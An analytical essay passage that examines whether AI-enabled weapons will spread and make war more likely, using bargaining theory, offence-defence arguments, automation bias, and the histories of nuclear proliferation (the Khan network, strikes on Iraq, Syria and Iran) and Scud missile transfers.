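These results match those of Bas and Coe (2012), who modeled the spread of new military technology in *Arms Diffusion and War*. They found that when one side already has a technology, war is more likely if its rival's acquisition of it would cause a shift in power that is large, likely and durable. The last row of the table shows why durability matters. A fall to 0.7 causes a war when it affects nine later periods, though it was harmless when it affected only one.

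The speed of spread therefore matters as well as its extent. If A's odds of winning a war fall gradually, B can offer enough compensation at each stage that A would rather accept it than fight, but if they collapse within a single period, B may be unable to offer enough. Of two technologies that reach the same number of countries, the one that spreads faster would be more likely to cause wars along the way.

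Leaks can also reduce the risk of war. Bas and Coe found that when neither side has a technology yet, war is more likely if the expected shift in power favors one side, for example because that side is more likely to get the technology. An open-weight model that two rivals download at the same time may leave their relative strength almost unchanged. A secret sale to one of them is more dangerous, even though fewer states end up with the capability.

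How far this applies to AI depends on what an attack could achieve. In the example, victory settles the dispute for good. But a state that bombs its neighbour's drone workshops will not stop the neighbour from downloading the software again, so it might have to occupy the country to gain much. A preventive strike makes more sense against something large and hard to replace, such as a chip factory or the data centre training a frontier model. Governments have attacked nuclear facilities for similar reasons.

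The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war shortly before one state succeeds. This is the extreme case in the model because the shift in power would be enormous and perhaps permanent. However, this risk depends on a rival believing the shift is coming. A government unsure whether superintelligence is near would be in the situation in the table's third row, or a safer one.

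Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are also commitment problems. Two states in such a race cannot share a monopoly, but they could agree that one will build the system and compensate the other. The state that held back would have to trust the builder to go on paying after the builder had become far stronger. Without that trust, the race could still end in war.

Fearon considers preventive motives more common in history than fear of an imminent attack, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is sweeping, and leaders who start a war have an obvious reason to describe it as necessary. Even so, preventive motives are probably the best theoretical reason to worry about the spread of AI weapons, because they can lead even rational leaders to war, however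 many great powers there are.

### When attack is easier than defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is compared with defence at a given level of technology and spending. Fearon shows that whether a technology that helps attackers makes war more likely depends on what "helps attackers" means, although many people assume that it always does.

Instability is dangerous when it means that a state has better odds if it strikes first. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by going to war. If it makes no difference who strikes first, A will accept any share above 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.6, so they have room to negotiate. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 when it strikes first and 0.4 when B does, A will demand at least 0.5 and B will concede at most 0.5. They no longer have room to negotiate, although neither state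 has become stronger overall. Drone swarms would have this effect if each state's swarm could destroy the other's aircraft on the ground.

Technology could instead reduce the losses and expense of attacking without improving the odds of success. This also narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, but it gives neither side a reason to fear a sudden attack that would break an acceptable bargain. A third possibility is that technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Fearon notes that this might even discourage war, since governments that care most about survival will avoid the gamble. A cyberattack that either disables a country's whole air-defence network or does nothing could be such a gamble.

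Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle. If he is right, AI weapons would be most dangerous between states that already have a serious quarrel.

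The balance between attack and defence can also change as both sides invest more in the same technology. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment favoured the attacker while spending was low and the defender once it was high enough.

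A simple calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program, each independently finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then use the flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 9% when *p* is 0.1, 25% when *p* is 0.5, and 9% again when *p* is 0.9. Improving AI could therefore make networks more vulnerable at first, then safer once it finds nearly every flaw.

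This result assumes that the two sides have equally good tools. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding the flaw and the defender has a 50% chance, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time. If the defender never installs the repairs, the attacker's success rate rises to 90%, however good the defender's tools are. Wide and even access to strong AI may therefore favour defence in cyberspace, but small states with neglected networks would remain easy targets. Drone warfare could also come to favour defence if defenders can eventually afford enough interceptors to cover a whole border, though interceptors may never become that cheap.

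The usual argument that the spread of weapons can prevent war does not apply well to drones. In a later debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious because an attacker risks losing its cities. A few thousand AI-guided drones might inflict serious losses on an invader, but they do not threaten anything comparable to the loss of its cities.

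### Speed, accidents and strength that nobody can count

Some risks come from features of AI itself. Armed forces want it partly because software can act faster than an opponent can respond. Horowitz writes that this speed could make leaders in a nuclear crisis fear losing a conventional war within hours. They might then order their forces to launch nuclear missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire them. People also rely more on intuition when they have to decide quickly.

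Faster software could also help, because a government that detects a missile launch sooner has more time to check whether the warning is real. AI that shortens the fighting is therefore more worrying than AI that detects an attack sooner, provided the detector works.

Machine-learning systems for detecting missile attacks have a serious limitation. They learn from examples, and nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks to train them on. Developers have to use simulated data, which may not resemble a real crisis. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but the incident shows how much can depend on someone being willing to overrule a computer.

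People are often too slow to overrule a machine. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, can cause this. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, false confidence in the tracking system of American Patriot missile batteries led to friendly fire.

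An accident becomes more likely as more states acquire AI-enabled weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each state had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident that year would be about 2% with two states and 18% with twenty. The real risk would vary with how well each military tests its systems, and a small force that has just bought its first autonomous weapons may test them poorly.

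Horowitz notes that governments may also struggle to convince others that an incident was an accident, because outsiders cannot see whether a system was acting autonomously. A ship's captain who turns the wrong way can apologise and explain. If an autonomous boat rams another country's patrol vessel, the boat's owner may have no proof that the software was at fault, and a state that had attacked deliberately would also blame the software.

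An attacker is harder to identify when many states have the same weapon. The victim of a secret attack can guess who was responsible if only two states have the weapon, but faces nineteen suspects if twenty do. A drone built from ordinary commercial parts may contain nothing that narrows the list. Deterrence is weaker when an attacker expects to stay anonymous, and a victim under pressure to respond may punish the wrong country. Good intelligence would often identify the attacker, but perhaps only after the crisis had ended.

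Military strength that depends on software is also hard to measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. An inspector could not use a physical measurement to determine whether a drone carries good targeting software, and an update could change the software the next day.

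This makes Fearon's other cause of war, private information, more important. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew from its spies and its own military reforms that it was stronger than Russia believed. Fearon explains that Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its plans would have made those plans less likely to work. AI and cyberweapons create an acute form of the same problem, because a state that proves it can break into an enemy's air-defence network shows the enemy where to look for the flaw.

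Finally, machines can reduce the casualties an attacker suffers. In the worked example, A keeps the peace when its losses from war would be 0.7, even though its position is about to collapse. If replacing soldiers with machines cuts those losses to 0.3, A attacks, because war is worth 1.3 and peace is worth at most 1.1. But a government that loses a drone instead of a pilot also has less reason to retaliate. Uncrewed weapons could therefore lead to more small clashes without making large wars more common, and whether that makes the world less stable depends on which of the two is measured.

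### Nuclear insecurity and the temptation to automate

Horowitz argues that how much risk a nuclear-armed state takks with AI depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and allow it to retaliate. A government sure of those forces gains little from an automated system that might fail, but one that fears losing them, or its leaders, before it can respond may accept more danger in order to act faster.

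The United States has submarines that are very hard to find, and in 2022 it committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to nuclear use. An American general said in 2016 that the B-21 bomber, then in development, would have a crew, partly because of its nuclear role. Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including a long-range underwater drone called Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by such weapons. He presents this as a prediction to test, since evidence about AI in nuclear forces is still scarce.

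One state's AI may make another state's AI more dangerous. Drones and image-recognition software could help track the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and sensor networks could listen for submarines in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A country that expects its missiles to be found and destroyed has a reason to automate its response or strike early.

Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make nuclear forces so easy to find. A truck can drive away after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and an attacker would have to find almost all the trucks at once. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. But a government that believes its weapons are vulnerable may not wait for proof that its enemy's system works, and that belief could be enough to make it take risks.

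Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. He expects the most danger in the first stage, when they are overconfident. If AI spreads to many militaries in quick succession, some will always be in that stage. Armed forces rarely publish their failures, which limits how much late adopters could learn from the mistakes of earlier ones.

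Agreements might reduce these dangers. Horowitz suggests one on autonomous incidents, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime. He also warns that states with insecure nuclear forces may refuse to promise human control over launches, though their promises would matter most.

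Most countries that acquire AI-enabled weapons have no nuclear weapons, so Horowitz's argument does not apply to them directly, but similar reasoning might. A small air force that could lose all its aircraft in one morning has more reason to automate its response than a large air force spread over many bases. If this reasoning holds, the most dangerous users of AI would be vulnerable states with powerful enemies, whether or not they were democracies.

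### Weapons in authoritarian hands

Dictators need obedient soldiers but often distrust the ones they have. Horowitz observes that a fighter squadron requires pilots who could, in theory, turn their weapons on the regime. If the aircraft are uncrewed, a small group of loyalists can direct a large force from a command post the ruler controls. AI might therefore let some dictators fight wars they cannot safely order today. It might also help them stay in power, which could matter more to their own citizens than to the international order.

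Horowitz expects the same distrust to make autocrats more willing to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A leader who suspects that officers might refuse to launch may prefer a system with fewer officers in it. Such a system would remove the kind of human judgement that Petrov exercised in 1983.

It is less certain that dictators would attack more often because they face weaker domestic checks. Voters and legislatures can punish a leader for a war with heavy losses, and political scientists have argued that democracies settle disputes more peacefully and choose wars they can win. Yet Monteiro notes that the United States, a democracy and the dominant power after the Cold War, still spent most of that period fighting. AI could also weaken domestic checks more in democracies than in dictatorships. If casualties turn voters against a war, replacing soldiers with machines would remove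 a restraint on democratic leaders that many dictators never had.

Fear of a coup can also slow adoption. Autocrats like to control the use of force personally, so they may at first dislike letting machines make decisions. Many also divide their forces into rival organisations so that none can seize power alone, and promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Horowitz recognises that large AI-enabled forces run from central command posts would conflict with this division. A network joining every sensor and weapon would work best if the rival organisations shared their data, and whoever gained control of the network would have the means to overthrow the ruler.

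An insecure dictator might therefore buy autonomous drones for a trusted guard unit long before connecting the whole army to an AI command system. The drones would do more to protect the regime than to threaten a strong neighbour. The greater international danger probably comes from autocrats who are secure enough at home to reorganise their armed forces but still fear enemies abroad.

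## Nuclear weapons: why fewer states acquired them than expected

Nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years, so we can check both steps of the argument against what happened. The United States began with a monopoly and lost it, partly through a leak. Eight other countries now have nuclear weapons, some of them poor or authoritarian, and India and Pakistan have fought each other since acquiring them.

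### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built it, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own, because he believed that Washington and London controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

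Spies account for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, in which ordinary explosives crush a ball of plutonium. A second physicist, Theodore Hall, sent less detailed material that supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office. Groves's security force read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

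Spying saved the Soviet Union about two years in building the atomic bomb, according to some estimates reported in an article from the Federation of American Scientists. Without spies, it might have needed six years instead of four. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb for lessons about later technologies, calls the spying a "dramatic success", though it saved less time than that phrase might suggest.

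Even with the stolen drawings, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium. The Manhattan Project had spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. The Soviet Union had to find ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, build reactors, and put hundreds of thousands of people to work, many of them prisoners. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge, also suspected that the stolen papers might be a trick, so Soviet scientists repeated much of the work to check them. If the two-year estimate is right, the leak shortened the capability lag by about a third, and the American monopoly would have ended soon anyway.

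The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and a large crew needed two days to assemble one. The Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe.

By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had some too. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly before it had built enough weapons to exploit it. This makes the case weaker evidence against an AI superpower than it appears, because a state with a decisive cyberweapon would not need eight years to make copies.

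### From four nuclear states to nine

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons.

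SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment from a Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the four that had nuclear weapons when Kennedy was president. South Africa also built bombs but gave them up.

Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, so the small number of nuclear-armed states today doesn't prove him wrong. The talks partly succeeded, producing a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground. China refused to sign it and tested its first bomb the next year.

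The main physical limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas and spin it in thousands of linked centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The alternative is to make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Both methods need unusual equipment and usually take years, which gives other governments time to notice and respond.

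West Germany and Japan could both have produced the material for a bomb, so scarcity does not explain why they never built one. Both had an American promise of protection. The United States could also threaten to withdraw such protection if an ally sought nuclear weapons. South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976.

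The superpowers sometimes worked together to prevent proliferation. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and both governments pressured South Africa, which called off the test but went on to build six bombs in secret. It dismantled them around 1990, as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and white minority rule was coming to an end.

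The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned much of this pressure into law. Five states could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they could buy civilian nuclear technology.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Early inspections covered only the sites that governments declared. Iraq used this gap in the 1980s to run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities, and the IAEA later asked members for wider access. The treaty has also lost political support. SIPRI notes that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document.

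Two countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes have since become warnings to others. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory in 1991, though Moscow controlled their launch. It sent them to Russia in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

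These limits affected the same countries at the same time, so nobody can say how many states each one kept from getting the bomb. Popular accounts probably give the treaty too much credit, because many of its members did not want a bomb. But the treaty also assured them that their neighbours were not building one, and without that assurance some might have changed their minds.

### The Khan network

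The most serious leak after 1949 began in the Netherlands. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, enriched uranium for power stations. In 1974, the year India first tested a nuclear device, Khan's employer had him translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He copied designs and gathered the names of the companies that made the parts. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan.

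Khan soon took charge of a new enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His buyers in Europe ordered special steel, vacuum valves and electrical equipment from Urenco's suppliers. Export rules mostly covered complete centrifuges, so companies could often sell the components legally. When governments tightened the rules, the buyers used front companies. China reportedly supplied a tested bomb design and some enriched uranium. Pakistan was probably able to build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft, and it tested several in 1998.

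Khan then turned the purchasing network into a sales network. He worked through middlemen in Dubai and later had a factory in Malaysia make centrifuge parts. Iran bought drawings and sample parts in 1987 and more components in the 1990s. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, perhaps in exchange for missile technology.

Libya ordered the most, seeking parts for 10,000 centrifuges, and also obtained plans for a bomb. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Gaddafi, who was already negotiating with London and Washington, renounced the programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

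Of Khan's three known customers, only North Korea has nuclear weapons, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads. Khan was not responsible for its first bomb, which it tested in 2006 using plutonium from its own reactor, but his centrifuges later helped it enrich uranium. Iran learned to enrich uranium but has no known bomb. Libya had money, drawings and crates of equipment but too few engineers, and it never produced any enriched uranium.

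Pakistan benefited most, as it stole one of Europe's most closely guarded technologies and then spent a decade learning to use it. Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge fits Libya well but Pakistan less well, because Pakistan was fairly poor and still managed to copy the technology, with a good deal of help from the companies that had made the original parts.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

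Governments have also tried to stop the spread by force. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded with a much larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had no determined weapons programme until the raid prompted one. Iraq might have built a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. After the war, inspectors dismantled what they found of the programme.

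Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 was more successful. Its aircraft bombed a nearly complete reactor that Syria had built in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to play it down and not retaliate. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Its program had depended on one foreign supplier and one building, and a civil war began in 2011.

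Iran was a much harder target because it had spread its programme over many sites, some deep underground, and had trained its own engineers. It also had a longer history of weapons work. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA had found no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, though Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

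Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, by the standard formula for enrichment effort. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope for each atom of uranium-235, and most of the effort goes into removing them. At 60%, fewer than one remains for each atom of uranium-235.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium when the attacks began. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if processed further. The IAEA does not know how much is left or where it is. Its inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and on 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In February 2026 the agency reported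 regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and this time the fighting continued. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported on 2 November, eight months into the war, that talks through Qatar had ended without a breakthrough. At the start of June 2026, inspectors gained access to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which the 2025 attacks had not damaged. By September they had not had access to any declared site since, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

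In mid-November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. On 12 June 2025 it had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. A week later, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

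Early American estimates of how long the 2025 attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran had no known bomb by November 2026, so the attacks have not failed. But they destroyed buildings at known locations and ended the inspections that tracked Iran's uranium. They also gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%.

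A few prominent Americans, including Navy Secretary Francis Matthews in 1950, called for war against the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. The Truman administration disowned the idea, and the Eisenhower administration later rejected it as policy.

In 1963 Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear sites and asked whether the Soviet Union might help or at least stand aside, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they bombed the same programme. The United States made clear it would object, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

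Fearon's logic of preventive war implies that the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs would be attacked, because the coming shift in power was large and widely expected. The likely retaliation seems to have determined which programs were attacked. The Soviet Union could have occupied Western Europe and China could have fought a very long war, whereas Iraq and Syria, which Israel did attack, could do little in return. This suggests that small states trying to acquire a feared weapon are in greater danger of attack than large ones.

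### Whether more nuclear states made the world safer

In 1981 Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing. Leaders can persuade themselves that they will win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, but not a war in which a few surviving enemy bombs would destroy several of their cities. A small arsenal is enough to deter a much stronger enemy if some of it would survive an attack. Waltz thought this would restrain dictators too, since they want to stay alive and in power.

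Sagan replied that the armed forces that run nuclear arsenals do not behave like a single careful person. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and are more willing than civilians to start it early. They also have routines and preferred weapons that may leave the arsenal open to attack. The US Navy's leaders at first had little enthusiasm for missile submarines, which became the safest part of the American deterrent. A new nuclear state with a military government might have no civilians able to overrule such preferences.

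Sagan also worried about accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Waltz could answer that no such accident has started a nuclear war. Sagan could reply that eighty years is a short time to judge a rare disaster by, and that a few of these incidents ended well mainly through luck. Both points are fair. The absence of nuclear war is compatible with a risk of almost zero, but also with a risk of 1% a year, which would still leave about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one.

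The Kargil war tested the two theories less than a year after India and Pakistan both conducted nuclear tests. Early in 1999 Pakistani soldiers, posing as local militants, occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and recaptured much of the ground in heavy fighting. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw.

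Sagan saw the war as a case of nuclear weapons making a military bolder. Pakistan's generals planned the operation with little civilian control and seem to have assumed that India would not dare to hit back hard. Bruce Riedel, an American official at the Washington meeting, later wrote that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised. Pakistani officials have denied making any such preparations.

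Waltz pointed to how small the 1999 war between India and Pakistan remained. When Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir in 1965, India invaded Pakistan itself. In 1999 India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, although this made the fighting more dangerous for its troops.

Both readings can be true, since nuclear weapons may have made a limited war more likely and a large one less likely. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. India was less restrained in May 2025. According to SIPRI, it attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz's theory can explain why they stopped, but it is less able to explain why a nuclear-armed state attacked such targets. One pair of countries cannot settle the question, and researchers have used statistics to look for a wider pattern.

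### How AI compares

The nuclear record is reassuring about AI only where the conditions that produced it also hold for AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cheap autonomous weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None; suppliers sell the parts commercially | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Visibility | Large plants, and traces that inspectors can sample | Small workshops, with the important part in software | Visible data centres, but an invisible model file |
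| Ease of copying | About a decade for Pakistan, even with stolen designs | Quick for software, slower for mass production | Quick with the file, slow without it |
| Usefulness in ordinary war | None since 1945 | High | High for intelligence, planning and cyberattack |
| Does possession deter? | Yes against invasion, less clearly against small attacks | Only by making an attack more expensive | Uncertain |

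Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and export controls might make them a bottleneck. But each bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it without limit. Chip controls could therefore limit how many states make frontier models but do much less to limit how many have one.

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth across a wall and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped. They would have no similar test for whether a government has a copy of a particular AI model. Large data centres are easy to find, so inspections could still help to monitor training. But the missing Iranian uranium shows that even a well-funded agency can lose track of a dangerous product small enough to fit in a few trucks, and a model file is far easier to hide.

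The nuclear comparison is least reassuring about copying, because a stolen AI model could partly make up for the shortage of engineers that caused Libya's nuclear program to fail, at least for cyberattack. A stolen model would not supply the factories needed to build advanced missiles and aircraft, so Libya's failure is probably still a good guide to those weapons.

Armies also want AI more than most of them wanted nuclear weapons. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs without weakening its ordinary forces. A country that gave up AI-guided drones while its neighbour kept them might lose the next border skirmish, so an ally's promise of protection would be a poorer substitute for AI than for nuclear weapons. A treaty like the NPT for military AI would require a much larger sacrifice from its members, which they would notice every time they fought.

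The spread of AI weapons is unlikely to frighten many states into keeping the peace, as Waltz expected nuclear weapons to do. Drones do not threaten the same kind of damage, and a cyberweapon does so only if the enemy has not already fixed the flaw it exploits. But a malfunction would usually do far less harm than the nuclear accident Sagan feared, unless it occurred in a system that a nuclear-armed government relied on to warn it of an attack.

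## Missiles, hacking tools and spyware: technologies that spread despite controls

Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few states can produce. Ballistic missiles, hacking tools and commercial spyware need no ingredient that scarce, and they have spread to dozens of countries through allies, thieves and companies. In this respect they resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, especially hacking tools and spyware, which are also software.

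### How the Scud reached Iran and Pakistan

The Scud B is a Soviet ballistic missile that carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 km. The Soviet Union supplied some to Egypt before the 1973 war with Israel but would not sell them to North Korea. North Korea took part in a Chinese missile project, which China cancelled in 1978.

Egypt then gave North Korea the Scud missiles that the two larger communist powers had not provided, though sources disagree about the date. *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez 1999), which relies heavily on interviews with unnamed officials, concludes that Egypt handed over a small number in 1979 or 1980. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Missile Overview* gives 1976 as another possibility, and the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* repeats an account in which two missiles arrived in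 1982 or 1983.

North Korea's engineers apparently used the Egyptian missiles only as models and never launched them. By early 1984 they had built copies, probably with engines and guidance systems taken from Soviet originals. They launched six that year, and three failed. Full production began in 1986, so by Bermudez's dates, copying an old missile took six or seven years. China helped with engines and metallurgy, and North Korea had already assembled anti-aircraft missiles.

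Iran, then at war with Iraq, was the first big customer. In 1985 it agreed to help pay for the programme in return for an option to buy missiles, and in 1987 it ordered 90 to 100. In 1988 it fired about 77 of them in 52 days, most at Baghdad. Iraq fired more missiles at Iran, which accepted a ceasefire that summer.

North Korea then extended the missile's range to 500 km by using a lighter warhead and lighter steel, and sold this version to Iran and Syria. With help from Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese engineers, it also enlarged the missile to about one and a half times its original length and width, producing the Nodong, which could hit Japan. Iranian and Pakistani observers watched a Nodong test in May 1993.

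In April 1998 Pakistan launched the Ghauri, a missile it described as its own design. Bermudez identifies it as a Nodong built in North Korea. Most of the hardware had gone to the laboratory of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who was selling centrifuge technology in the same years. Three months later Iran tested its own version, the Shehab 3, which exploded after about 100 seconds. These tests came almost two decades after Egypt supplied North Korea with Scuds, the missiles on which it based the Nodong.

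Some buyers of North Korea's missiles got poor value. The United Arab Emirates bought about 25 of the early ones in 1989, disliked their quality and put them in storage. Syria had guidance problems that North Korea apparently never solved, so Syria turned to China. Even so, CSIS's *Hwasong-5* lists ten countries to which North Korea sold, or planned to sell, its Scud copy, including Egypt, which had supplied North Korea with the original Scuds.

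The missiles mattered most when a country could arm them with nuclear warheads. Pakistan had wanted a missile that could reach important targets deep inside India, and it tested nuclear weapons a month after the Ghauri's first flight. Iran gained a way to hit cities that its ageing air force could not easily reach, and in June 2025 it fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, including some developed from the Shehab 3. The missiles changed the regional balance, but they did not enable either country to challenge a great power far from home.

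### What the missile export rules slowed

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement that began in April 1987, when the Scud trade was already under way. Its members, now 35, agree to restrict exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The 500 kg figure was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of systems above these thresholds (Category I), but have more freedom over Category II, which covers smaller systems and many components. Each government makes its own export decisions and faces no penalty for bad ones.

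North Korea, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. Bermudez estimates that North Korea exported 250 missiles and related technology worth $580 million between 1987 and 1992, the first years of the control regime.

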